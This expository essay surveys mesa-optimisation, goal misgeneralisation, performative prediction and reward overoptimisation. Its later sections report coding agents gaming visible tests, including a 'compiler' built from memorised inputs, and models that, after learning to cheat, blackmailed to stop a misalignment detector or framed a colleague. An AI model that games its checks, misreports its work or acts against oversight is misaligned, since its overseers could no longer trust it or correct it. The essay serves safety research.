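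Vlad Mikulik, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, accepted much of this. In replies collected in *All of Vlad Mikulik's Comments + Replies*, he separated two claims that the paper had combined. He was happy to drop the claim that agents are well described as optimisers, which he called "Optimisers". He wanted to keep "Mesa≠Base", the claim that a system's own goals generally differ from the reward, however those goals are best described, because it identifies a possible cause of malign generalisation. A system that competently pursues goals that differ from the reward may produce results that are arbitrarily bad by the standard of the reward.

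Mikulik thought that "malign generalisation" alone was not specific enough, because it doesn't mention goals. He suspected that any solution would have to start from a definite view of how agents are structured and show that real systems fit it. Barnett replied that it was better to describe what happens, without a theory, until someone had a good one. They still disagreed about how much theory to include. Mikulik thought a description could assume goal-directedness but not optimisation. He also admitted that he usually used "mesa-optimiser" loosely, to mean Shah's middle level.

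His position seems the most useful in the exchange. It covers the key-collecting network without treating every wrong answer from a classifier as the same problem. But it depends on telling when a system has a goal, and none of the participants offered a precise test for that.

Hubinger continued to focus on search. He wrote that the models he was most worried about all do some sort of search internally, at least to the extent that humans do, though he was definitely uncertain about this. If he was right, he saw a possible advantage in that researchers might be able to separate such a model into parts and examine its objective. Mikulik later asked him about a "bag of heuristics" that reliably leads to states the base objective scores badly. Hubinger said he probably wouldn't call it a mesa-optimiser unless the heuristics guided something like a planning process. He would probably count humans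 as mesa-optimisers, but fairly untypical ones.

### The demand for a realistic example

Dai also asked for a realistic case of malign generalisation without mesa-optimisation. Barnett admitted he hadn't argued the point adequately and tried to supply an example in *Malign generalization without internal search* (2020). He described an agent that repeatedly checks which of several situations it is in and carries out the response stored for it. Programmers would write this as a series of "if" statements.

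His example is a lunar lander in a simulation. The real landing pad lies between two flags, but in training it is always painted red as well. The lander might then learn these rules:

| Position of red ground | Left thruster | Right thruster |
|---|---|---|
| To the left | 45% | 50% |
| To the right | 50% | 45% |
| Directly below | 35% | 35% |

On a map with a blue landing pad and a red crater, the lander would steer itself skilfully into the crater. An observer could say that it mistakes the crater for a landing pad. One could equally say that its goal is to reach red ground, since it has located the red ground correctly and learning more about the terrain wouldn't necessarily change where it goes. Barnett argued that neither description makes the failure harmless or requires any search.

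Barnett recognised that the lander is far too simple to threaten anyone, so he imagined a much more capable agent with the same outer structure. Its stored responses include complicated procedures, such as proving a theorem or computing the fastest route to Paris. A commenter objected that finding the fastest route is itself a search. Barnett replied that this search wasn't what had gone wrong.

Suppose a delivery vehicle has learned to treat any building with a red sign as the depot, because every depot in training had one. It passes the building's address to a route planner, which finds the fastest way there. The planner's objective is what the engineers intended, so an inspector who read it would see nothing wrong. The vehicle still goes to the wrong building because its destination came from a simple rule. Search can therefore make a system competent without being the source of its wrong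 goal.

But this doesn't fully answer Dai. The lander has no search and isn't dangerous, while the more capable agent might be dangerous but relies on search for some abilities. The same commenter had asked why humans evolved to search over actions if bundles of heuristics would have worked as well in their environments. They withdrew the objection after realising that Barnett allowed searching procedures inside his agent, but the question still applies to anyone who thinks an agent could do without search entirely. Another commenter suggested looking at ants, which sometimes follow one another in a circle, called a death spiral. Simple behaviour spread across many ants usually works as a search, but it can go badly wrong in ways that are hard to predict from one ant's behaviour.

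Hubinger thought that the more capable agent was simply an optimiser whose objective depended on the situation. Barnett asked what objective a person would have after being told to become a doctor if a coin landed heads and a lawyer if it landed tails. He thought it more natural to say that the person was following an instruction than to invent a function that rewards the right career for each result. Hubinger saw nothing unnatural about an objective made of separate pieces, and said that a short list of fixed rules would be easy to read. He was more concerned about systems whose objectives change in response to their own optimisation, as human objectives seem to, because the objectives and the optimisation could become very hard to disentangle. He accepted that simple agents could stay competent while pursuing the wrong objective. He still thought that capabilities robust enough to pose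 a serious risk would need optimisation, though he remained "pretty uncertain".

### Wrong goals in the laboratory

Most of this argument took place before anyone had run careful experiments. Langosco and colleagues (2022) then trained reinforcement-learning agents in several small games and changed one feature of each game after training. In CoinRun, the agent is rewarded for reaching a coin in a level full of obstacles and enemies. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles and enemies, but it ran to the end of the level instead of going for the coin. They also found that the wall at the right-hand end influenced the network much more than the coin did.

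They found similar failures elsewhere. An agent that had always found cheese in the upper right corner of a maze kept going to that corner after the cheese was moved. An agent that had learned to reach a yellow gem went to a yellow star when it had to choose between the star and a red gem. In Barnett's game, an agent trained with scarce keys collected too many of them when keys became common.

This is usually called goal misgeneralisation. Langosco and colleagues use the term when a reinforcement-learning agent still acts capably in new conditions but earns little reward because it appears to optimise a different reward. Applying this definition takes some judgement. A critic could say that the CoinRun agent lacked ability because it never learned how to pursue coins. The researchers thought it more natural to say that the agent had learned to get through levels and had the wrong objective,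 but they accepted that the boundary is unclear, because any behaviour perfectly satisfies some objective.

In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah and other researchers at DeepMind extended the idea beyond reinforcement learning. Their definition also drops the assumptions Hubinger and colleagues made about a system's internal structure. It includes cases where the agent's own behaviour creates the new conditions. In the chests-and-keys game, for example, an agent that opens every chest produces a maze in which keys are worthless.

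In *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) describe one example from their earlier work, in which they hadn't been trying to produce a failure. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, an expert agent visited them correctly, so following the expert was a good way to earn reward. After training, the researchers replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent kept following the anti-expert even though it could observe the negative rewards it was collecting.

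They also tested Gopher, a large language model, on simple arithmetic with unknown quantities. Gopher had to ask for the value of each unknown in an expression such as x + y − 3 and then work out the answer. The prompt contained ten examples, each with two unknowns. They then gave Gopher expressions with zero, one or three unknowns. It handled one and three correctly, but when there were none it always asked at least one needless question, such as "What's 6?", before answering.

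Gopher had generalised well from two unknowns to three, so the failure wasn't simply confusion about the task. It is less clear whether Gopher had the goal of asking questions. All ten examples contained questions, and a model that had picked up "ask something, then answer" as a format would behave the same way. The test also involved only one early language model with a ten-example prompt, which is too little to show how often the much more capable models of 2026 learn wrong goals in training. Shah and colleagues called for work on how likely goal misgeneralisation is in practice.

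### When no rule fits

Barnett's lander proves by construction that a system can competently pursue a wrong goal without internal search, since anyone can read its rules and see that it compares nothing. The experiments show that ordinary training does produce wrong goals, but not that the agents lacked internal search. The CoinRun analysis identified what the network responded to, but not the algorithm it ran, and the researchers said explicitly that they hadn't demonstrated mesa-optimisation.

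These cases provide little evidence about whether heuristics alone could make a system dangerous in unfamiliar conditions. A larger maze is new to the agent, but it has the same kinds of walls and corridors, so the same rules still work. A better test would put the keys behind an obstacle that never appeared in training, such as a gate that opens only when the agent pushes a block onto a switch. An agent with two rules would walk up and down beside the gate, while one that could predict the effect of moving the block might get through. If a trained agent got through many different obstacles of this kind without comparing plans, Hubinger's expectation would be much harder to defend.

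The prison example suggests why unfamiliar obstacles matter. An operator who relies on five independent safeguards assumes that nothing will make them all fail together, and a system that plans around them breaks that assumption. A system that follows habits would normally get past all five only by luck, though its training may have included similar safeguards, or the safeguards may share a weakness that one habit happens to exploit. A system may also face no safeguards because its operators have given it control of something important. For example, the red-seeking lander could destroy a spacecraft without a plan if its engineers had put it in charge of the thrusters.

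## Optimisation through feedback from the outside world

A search can also happen around a model rather than inside it. The model's outputs affect people, markets or files, which then affect the inputs it receives, the data its developers train it on, or their decision to keep it. If any part of this loop favours outputs that lead to higher scores, the loop can push events in one direction, even if the model does not compare any options. Flint's definition covers such cases because it applies to whole physical systems. Someone using the narrow definition could inspect every weight in the model and find no optimiser.

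### Predictions that change what they predict

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that any economic forecast published with enough authority would cause activity that changed the outcome and invalidated the forecast. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes a reply by three later scholars, who showed that an accurate forecast can exist as long as the outcome responds continuously to the forecast. As the published probability rises smoothly from 0% to 100%, the true probability also changes smoothly, so the two must be equal at some point. Publishing a forecast can also make it less accurate, as when a warning of heavy traffic on one road sends drivers to another.

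Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, brought the problem into machine learning. In their example, a bank predicts that a loan applicant is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. In ordinary supervised learning, the data come from a fixed distribution. Here they come from D(θ), the distribution that results from using a model with weights θ, and the model's expected loss is

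PR(θ) = E[ ℓ(Z; θ) ], with Z drawn from D(θ)

where Z is a data point and ℓ is the loss on it. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest PR of all. It is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data it produces, in which case retraining leaves it unchanged. The two can differ.

Suppose a group of applicants defaults at a rate of 0.6 + 0.2p, where p is the bank's prediction. (The numbers follow a coin-flipping example in the paper.) If the bank starts by predicting 50%, it observes a default rate of 70%. It retrains, predicts 70% and observes 74%. The next round gives 74.8%, and further rounds approach 75%, where the prediction matches the default rate. The expected squared error at 75% is 0.1875. A prediction of 83.3% would have a slightly lower error, about 0.1833, even though the true default rate would be only 76.7%. The less accurate prediction scores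 better because it makes more people default, and outcomes are easier to predict when they are closer to certain.

Retraining doesn't find the 83.3% prediction, because each round treats the latest data as given. Finding it would require trying different predictions and comparing their losses after borrowers had reacted. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a stable point if the loss function is well behaved and the data don't respond too sharply to the model. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends such guarantees to many more learning problems and concludes that standard supervised learning algorithms tend towards equilibrium in these settings.

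An equilibrium can still be harmful. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2019) describes a system that predicts more crime in areas with large minority populations. The police patrol those areas more, so they find more crime there, and training on the new records reinforces the original assumption. No part of this loop needs to compare possible futures. According to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), developers can always find calibrated predictions efficiently (events given a 30% chance, for example, happen about 30% of the time), even when the predictions shape events, but the results aren't always desirable.

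### Choosing between self-fulfilling forecasts

Selection enters when somebody chooses among forecasters. Suppose that a company forecasts fuel shortages in many similar towns. If it announces a 5% chance of a shortage, people buy fuel as usual and a shortage happens 5% of the time. If it announces 50%, people rush to fill their tanks and a shortage happens half the time. Both forecasts are self-fulfilling, and both are perfectly honest. Their expected squared errors are

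- for 5%: 0.05 × 0.95² + 0.95 × 0.05² = 0.0475
- for 50%: 0.5 × 0.5² + 0.5 × 0.5² = 0.25

If the company tries one forecaster in half the towns and the other in the rest, then keeps the more accurate one, it will almost certainly keep the one that steers events to 5%. Neither forecaster has to model its own influence, because the company's selection process is the optimiser. The company meant to select for accuracy, but it has also selected a future with fewer shortages.

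That result happens to be good, but a self-fulfilling forecast of 95% would also have an expected error of 0.0475. Scoring forecasts for accuracy favours predictable outcomes, whether or not anyone wants them. The test also depends on each forecaster having its own towns. If both made forecasts for the same town and the public believed only one of them, the believed forecast would have the lower expected error in either case. The errors would be 0.0475 against 0.25 if people believed the 5% forecast, and 0.25 against 0.4525 if they believed the other.

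A forecaster that understands its influence on events creates a further problem. Forecasters are often judged by a proper scoring rule, such as squared error, under which they get the best expected score by reporting their true beliefs. But most work on scoring rules assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the event, as *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out. Chan (2022) showed in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* that without this assumption, proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating the world.

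Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. If it announces a probability p, the true probability becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The forecast is self-fulfilling at 10%, 60% and 90%, where the last term is zero. Repeated retraining moves a forecast of 50% down to 10% and a forecast of 70% up to 90%. The 60% forecast is unstable, because after any small change, retraining moves it towards 10% or 90%.

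The forecasts of 10% and 90% have the same expected squared error, 0.09, so the score gives the AI no reason to prefer that the bank survives. The forecast with the lowest expected error isn't self-fulfilling. If the AI announces that a run is certain, the formula gives a true probability of 94.6% and an expected error of 0.054. An AI that only maximised its score would therefore make a false announcement and very probably cause the run.

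Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions about how events respond to the forecast, the best-scoring report almost never matches the forecaster's real beliefs. In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes, the best-scoring report was on average 0.1 away from the true probabilities. With only two outcomes, a specially designed scoring rule can make the inaccuracy arbitrarily small, but the stakes at some probabilities then have to be exponentially larger than at others. With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can guarantee arbitrarily small inaccuracy.

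They suggest instead holding the outcome probabilities fixed while choosing the best forecast, then updating the probabilities and repeating. This is the retraining process described above. It leads to honest forecasts, and the one it reaches depends on the starting point, so the model isn't choosing among futures. They think this could make AI forecasters safer. But the protection covers only the training of one model. If engineers trained twenty forecasters this way, each affecting its own audience, and kept the most accurate, they would again be selecting among self-fulfilling forecasts.

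### Recommenders that change their audience

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested when training exploits changes in an algorithm's input data that the algorithm itself causes. For example, a news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by getting better at prediction or by ending up with users who are easier to predict. They call the incentive for the second route hidden if the system would not learn to take it, even with unlimited capacity and experience. Changing the training method can then expose the incentive, even though the scoring stays the same.

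They built two simple tests. In the first, a system predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so zero is the best prediction for each. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. Doing this adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now and makes the next round easier. A system that behaves as intended keeps predicting zero for both numbers.

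The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Its rewards are:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current reward by 0.5 but lowers the next round's reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates therefore averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers set the learning algorithm to count only the current reward, so in this test defecting is the intended behaviour, and cooperating means the agent has exploited its influence on the future.

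Ordinary training almost never exposed the incentive in either test. Adding population-based training, which trains many systems side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, often made systems fail the tests, especially when the population was large and replacements were frequent. Each system still learned from its immediate results, but the copying favoured systems that benefited from their own earlier choices. An outer loop that used REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement-learning method, also caused failures in the second test, but only when it added up rewards over more than one step.

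The failure sometimes occurred without an outer loop. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, learned to cooperate most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. Because the agent usually repeated its last move, it mostly cooperated after cooperating, for a reward of 0, or defected after defecting, for a reward of −0.5. This made cooperation look better than it was for a single round. The failure occurred only when the agent started with an artificial memory of a bad result from defecting and was treated in the first round as having just cooperated. Without that start, it always learned to defect.

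Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping as a remedy. They ran several copies of the environment and moved every system to a different copy after each step, so that any benefit from a system's influence went to another system. This reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly its original level in both tests, although with 10 systems and replacement after every step, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It also prevented agents from cooperating most of the time in any of the Q-learning runs.

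The third experiment simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing a user an article made that type of user more interested in similar articles, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. Each recommender was a small network that learned to predict which article a user would click. In 20 trials, the researchers compared groups of 20 recommenders with and without population-based training, which copied the most accurate ones every 10 steps. The copying made the recommenders accurate sooner, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. After a few hundred steps, one type of user usually dominated the site.

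At the same level of accuracy, population-based training caused more change than ordinary training when accuracy was above 60%, and less when it was below. The researchers took this to mean that only fairly strong predictors could exploit the incentive. Context swapping didn't help here. As the audiences grew apart, a recommender that moved between them kept facing users who needed different predictions.

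The researchers had built the influence on users into the simulation, and their results held only if the mix of users changed faster than the interests of each type. The experiment therefore can't show how strong the effect is on a real site. It does show that the optimiser would be the copying process, which compared the small networks' results and kept the recommenders whose users had become predictable. None of the networks had to plan to drive anyone away. Engineers wanted the process to find accurate recommenders, but not ones that became accurate by changing the users. A company could do much the same by hand if it tried several recommenders on separate groups of users for a month and kept the most accurate.

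Several systems can also together cause a result that none of them would cause alone, which Manheim calls accidental steering. Suppose five delivery companies use route planners that all send vans down the same quiet street. Any one company's vans would save time, but together they block the street. The blockage is an unintended effect of optimisers that their designers wanted, each working as intended on a map that leaves out the other four companies.

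### Language models that see the results of their outputs

A language model can improve its results over several attempts without any change to its weights if it can read the outcome of the previous one. Pan, Jones, Jagadeesan and Steinhardt (2024) studied this in *Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*. They use "in-context reward hacking" for cases where a model in use optimises an objective, possibly an unstated one, and causes harmful side effects in the process. In ordinary reward hacking, by contrast, training rewards a model for exploiting a flaw in the measure used to score it.

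Pan and colleagues describe two mechanisms. In output refinement, the model revises an earlier output based on how it performed. For example, an agent that tries to increase engagement on Twitter may reread its earlier posts and make the next ones more controversial, which raises both engagement and toxicity. In policy refinement, the model changes its general approach. For example, an agent that can't pay a bill because the account balance is too low may transfer funds from another account without permission. They argue that tests on fixed sets of questions miss the worst of this behaviour, because the harm develops only after the model's outputs have affected its later inputs.

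Much of the search can take place outside the model. Suppose a program publishes four drafts of a post, measures which is most popular, and asks the model for four variations on it. Choosing the best of four supplies 2 bits of optimisation in Yudkowsky's sense, so five rounds could supply up to 10 bits if each improvement carried over to the next. The model only writes the variations, while readers supply the scores and the program selects the most popular post. Whoever set up the program intended it to optimise engagement, but probably didn't intend it to do so by making people angry.

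### A text predictor and a script

The pseudonymous writer Veedrac imagined a more extreme version in *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022). The essay describes a language model whose developer believes that its limitations make it safe. It has no goals and no memory between runs, and in a single run it can do only about as much thinking as a person does in ten seconds. The developer asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. Asked for a better way, it writes a short script that does three things:

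1. It asks the model for a list of ideas for getting paperclips.
2. It asks the model, separately for each idea, for code that would carry it out.
3. It runs each piece of code.

The developer decides not to run the script, and Veedrac then considers what might have happened if the developer had run it. The script might have crashed, or ordered a great many paperclips. But one call to the model might have detected that the programs weren't coordinating, and written code to pass information between them. Later calls could have improved that code, until one branch stored its results in a database and shut down the less organised branches. The model's weights would have stayed the same while a powerful optimiser developed in the programs around the model.

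Veedrac uses "optimality" for how closely something approaches a best answer. The essay's thesis is that systems that are extremely good at general tasks bring dangerous options within reach, and that an agent is simply one effective tool for acting on them. The story needs several things to be true:

- Training on text produces a model that can write useful programs in response to requests unlike any in its training data.
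- A program that calls the model is among the best answers to some ordinary request, and the model finds it.
- Somebody runs the program on a computer where it can affect other things.
- The program keeps working despite its mistakes.
- Some calls improve the process itself, and later calls build on the improvements.
- This continues to a dangerous level before anybody stops it.

The first three were speculative in 2022 but are much less so now that developers sell assistants that write and run code. One commenter on the essay had already warned that somebody could build a tool that ran such code at the press of a button. The fourth is harder than it sounds, as the essay's example shows. Veedrac acknowledges that the model made up the command for calling itself, so the script would fail at the first step. Even with a working command, the model would receive a request for code without the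 idea, because the script as printed misspells the variable that holds each idea.

The argument depends mostly on the last two conditions, which the essay illustrates but does not argue for. In the comments on *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, one reader asked why a text predictor with no conception of itself would take responsibility for coordinating anything. Veedrac answered that the prompt could describe the surrounding system and its goal, and the model would only have to continue the text sensibly. Another reader asked how one program could shut down the others. Veedrac replied that they would all run with the same permissions, so any of them could issue the command. An operator who gave each program separate, restricted permissions would block that step.

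The optimiser in this story is the loop of model, script and computer. The developer didn't train the model to pursue paperclips, and the model didn't need to have that goal itself. But whoever ran the script would be starting a process with a stated goal, so the optimisation would be only partly unintended. A company that builds such a loop on purpose, as makers of coding assistants do, intends the optimisation but may not foresee how far the loop will go.

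### Are agency and optimisation power separate?

The most direct criticism in the comments is of the essay's central claim. One reader summarised it as "Agency is orthogonal to optimization power", meaning that a system can have any amount of one with any amount of the other, and Veedrac accepted the summary as reasonable. A critic called the claim "clearly false for any reasonable definitions" of the two terms, and thought that Veedrac had presented an intuition as an argument and that the essay read more like a story.

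Veedrac replied that working out a good plan is a different ability from carrying it out or wanting it carried out. The critic answered that people have to keep thinking while they carry out a plan, so planning and execution can't be separated so neatly. Veedrac said that the system in the story does choose its actions one at a time, but that choosing a good next action is still different from being the agent that takes it. The critic admitted to not having read the essay very carefully, but thought the objection still applied to this version of the claim.

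The dispute depends partly on definitions. By Yudkowsky's measure, Filan's bottle cap has a great deal of optimisation power and no agency. Veedrac gives a nuclear weapon as a similar example. But when conditions keep changing, a system usually has to observe them and respond to reach an unlikely outcome, and much of what people call agency consists of doing that. Calling optimisation and agency "orthogonal" is therefore too strong. This criticism does not refute the weaker claim that a model without goals of its own can produce an answer that is dangerous when someone acts on it.

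Other readers questioned whether highly optimised answers are dangerous in general. One pointed out that an extremely precise measurement of a piece of wood is a harmless number, although the equipment needed to obtain it might be dangerous. Veedrac agreed that the number is harmless, but said this is because the task allows so little freedom. Asking instead for the shortest program that would carry out the measurement would leave room for all sorts of side effects. Another reader called "general optimality" a fake concept, because no method can compress every possible book. Veedrac replied that a system can still improve across the range of tasks people care about. That is enough for the essay's argument, but the essay gives no way to estimate how much improvement would make an ordinary request dangerous.

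## Is it a separate risk from intended optimisation?

Intended optimisation can also do harm, and researchers have measured its failures in much more detail than they have studied unintended optimisation. If both go wrong for the same reasons, a separate category may not be worth having.

### When a measure becomes a target

Goodhart's law is the adage that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth describes a university department that uses its number of publications as a proxy for successful research. At first the two rise together. Later the staff start publishing variations of the same paper, so the count keeps rising while the research gets worse.

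Neth also gives a numerical example. Suppose people care about happiness, x, and beauty, y, and the true value of a situation is x + y. Resources are limited, so 2ˣ + 2ʸ can be at most 20. The true value is highest, at about 6.64, when x and y are both about 3.32. But beauty is hard to measure, so someone maximises x alone and ends with x at about 4.25 and y at zero. If x and y were both 3 at the start, the true value has fallen from 6 to 4.25. If both were 2, it has risen slightly, from 4 to 4.25. The example uses a model from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in which maximising a proxy drives everything the proxy leaves out to its lowest possible level. Whether this does harm overall depends on how low that level is and how good things were before.

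The best-known measurements of this effect in AI come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The paper studied reward models, which are networks that predict which of two answers people would prefer. Developers use them to score a language model's answers because asking people every time would cost too much. The researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its scores "gold". They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on its judgements, then optimised a language model against one proxy at a time.

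The simplest method, best-of-n, has the language model write n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. The gold score of the chosen answer followed the curve

R = d(α − βd)

Here α and β are constants that depend on the proxy, and d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the curve gives these scores:

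| Answers compared (n) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The proxy's score rises with each row of the table, so a developer who looked only at that score would see steady improvement. For reinforcement learning the formula is R = d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls, but more gradually. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

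Proxies that were larger or had more training data gave better gold scores. Using a larger language model did not make the problem worse. Penalising the language model for moving away from its original answers had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early.

Random error in the proxy is not enough to explain the fall. If the proxy's score were the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, half of any gain in the proxy score would be real, and the true score would never go down. So either the noise had some other distribution or the search found answers that the proxy systematically overrated.

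Later work suggests that the curve also appears in other set-ups. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a law that takes account of how much preference data was used to train the proxy. It explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their tests, which used a gold model with 70 billion parameters.

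All the optimisation in these experiments was deliberate. In best-of-n, the language model doesn't change, and the search is a program that picks the highest-scoring of n outputs.

### Reward hacking by trained agents

Developers now train coding agents by rewarding them for passing a set of tests, so the tests become the proxy. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a parser for a simple data format to an operating-system kernel. The agents could run visible tests, which checked each feature separately. Hidden tests checked the same features in combination. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test might do both in one query.

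The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often failed the hidden ones. For the agent Claude Code, the average gap between the two pass rates was 43 to 48 percentage points. The worst gaps (the 90th percentile) grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Giving agents more attempts did not remove the gap and sometimes widened it. One agent's 2,900-line "compiler" was really a table of memorised test inputs.

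Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, which seems too strong. Weaker models had larger gaps, and a model that can't make its features work together would fail the hidden tests without exploiting anything. The fake compiler is a much clearer case of reward hacking.

*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) found that nearly every coding model tested tried to obtain answers instead of working them out, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui attributes this to a shortcut learned in training environments where answers leaked, though tests of finished models can't confirm that. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 seemed to be trying mainly to understand how their evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

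Reward hacking can also lead to behaviour unrelated to the reward. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported this in 2025, and Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced it with the open model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They trained the model on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests and hinted at two ways to cheat. By the end of training, the runs that learned to cheat did so almost every time. They then put the models in unrelated situations. In one, a model could use blackmail to stop its company from installing a system that would detect misaligned behaviour. In another, it could frame a human colleague for breaking financial rules.

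In runs where the model learned to cheat, misalignment rose clearly during training, reaching between 0.25 and 0.36 on a combined measure. It did not rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable prevented most of the increase, even though the model still cheated. Jose and Stastny also tried teaching models beforehand that reward hacking was acceptable, using about 56,000 synthetic documents. These models spoke well of reward hacking when asked, but after the same training they scored between 0.37 and 0.55. The evidence comes from only one model and a handful of runs per condition, and Jose and Stastny note that another group found no benefit from the prompt that worked in their own experiments.

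### Four combinations

Designers may or may not intend a system to optimise, and they may or may not want the objective it optimises for. The table gives a documented case of each combination.

| | Objective wanted | Objective not wanted |
|---|---|---|
| **Optimisation intended** | Chess and Go programs with a hand-written tree search for winning moves | The coding agent that worked towards passing visible tests and produced a table of memorised inputs |
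| **Optimisation not intended** | Small transformers that learned a form of gradient descent to predict sequences of numbers | Krueger and colleagues' agents, which came to exploit their influence on later rewards once the researchers added population-based training |

The transformers are the harmless case, since the optimiser they learned does what anyone using the network would want. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, list this kind of run-time optimisation among the mechanisms that generally help models handle new inputs. A rule against all unplanned optimisation would ban this kind too.

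The case in the bottom right-hand corner counts only under a broad definition, because the unwanted pressure came from copying successful agents, none of which had to plan. For an example that fits the narrow definition, researchers would need a network that had learned to search without anyone intending it to, and whose search had an objective nobody wanted. None of the networks in the interpretability studies described earlier meets both conditions, not even the Sokoban agent, which used its plans to solve the puzzle as intended.

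### What unplanned search would add

Safety arguments often rely on some part of a system being passive. For example, a company might let an AI agent make payments because a separate network checks each one. The engineers believe the checker only sorts payments into normal and suspicious, and they know it misses 1% of fraudulent ones. If a theft needs three payments to get through, and the misses are independent, the chance of success is one in a million (0.01³). But if the checker chooses its outputs to achieve some objective of its own, and letting these three payments through would help, all three might pass. The engineers would get no warning, because their calculation was correct for a checker that only sorts payments.

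However, a passive checker can fail in the same way if something else is searching for its mistakes. As far as anyone knows, the reward models in the experiments by Gao and colleagues only scored answers, and best-of-n still found the answers they overrated. But engineers using best-of-n know that a search is running and how many answers it compares, so they can compare fewer or have people check the winners. They would have no reason to take such precautions against a search they didn't know about. So safety reviewers have good reason to ask about unplanned search separately, even if the resulting failure looks just like an ordinary one.

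The lack of a written objective is a weaker reason to treat unplanned optimisation as special, because it applies to every learned optimiser, including those that developers wanted. None of them has a line of code in which to look for a mistake in the learned objective. Anyone could read the tests that Jose and Stastny used for their reward, but those tests contain nothing about blackmail. The objective is in the code when engineers write the search themselves, as they did for chess. By this standard, a coding agent trained to plan would count as an unplanned optimiser.

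Developers at least know what they were trying to make the coding agent do, so they can make a first guess at its objective and test for ways it might depart from that guess. If a network that labels photographs had begun to search for something, they would have no such guess and wouldn't know what to test for.

The remedies may differ too. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that developers might not need to align mesa-optimisers if they could prevent training from producing them, for example with the narrow tasks and time penalties discussed earlier. For a coding agent, these measures would remove much of the ability customers pay for.

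Limits on optimisation can also help with intended optimisers. In the invented example above, stopping at 148 answers gives a better result than going on to 60,000. Maier and colleagues go much further and call for a limit on how strongly anyone optimises general-purpose AI systems. They argue that a trained model always differs somewhat from what its developers intended, that strong optimisation can turn such a difference into a disaster, and that nobody can tell beforehand how much optimisation that would take.

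The last step is open to question, because a difference between proxy and goal does not always cause a collapse, as Neth's second starting point shows. Gao and colleagues could also predict the best achievable gold scores for reward models of different sizes, but only because they had a gold model to measure against. Developers of general-purpose systems have no comparable measure of what people want. In any case, the remedies differ mainly in how much they reduce a system's usefulness. Preventing search may barely affect a spam filter, but it defeats the purpose of a planner.

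### Intentions are not in the weights

Suppose one company tries to train a planner and another tries to train a simple predictor, but they end up with networks that have exactly the same weights. If the companies put these networks to the same use, the networks will behave identically and do the same damage. The designers' intentions are not a property of the network, so they can't be what makes it dangerous.

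The way that Maier and colleagues account for training errors has the same implication. They divide the amount by which a model falls short of the ideal into three parts:

excess loss = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error

Approximation error arises because the network can't represent the ideal function. Estimation error arises because the training data are limited, and optimisation error because training stops before reaching the best fit to those data. Suppose the ideal function has a loss of 0.10 on real-world data. The best function the network could represent has a loss of 0.12, the function that best fits the training data has 0.15, and the trained model has 0.16. The approximation error is then 0.02, the estimation error 0.03 and the optimisation error 0.01. The calculation is the same whether or not the model searches, and whether or not anyone intended it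 to. Maier and colleagues treat a badly chosen objective as another source of error that leads to the same kind of failure.

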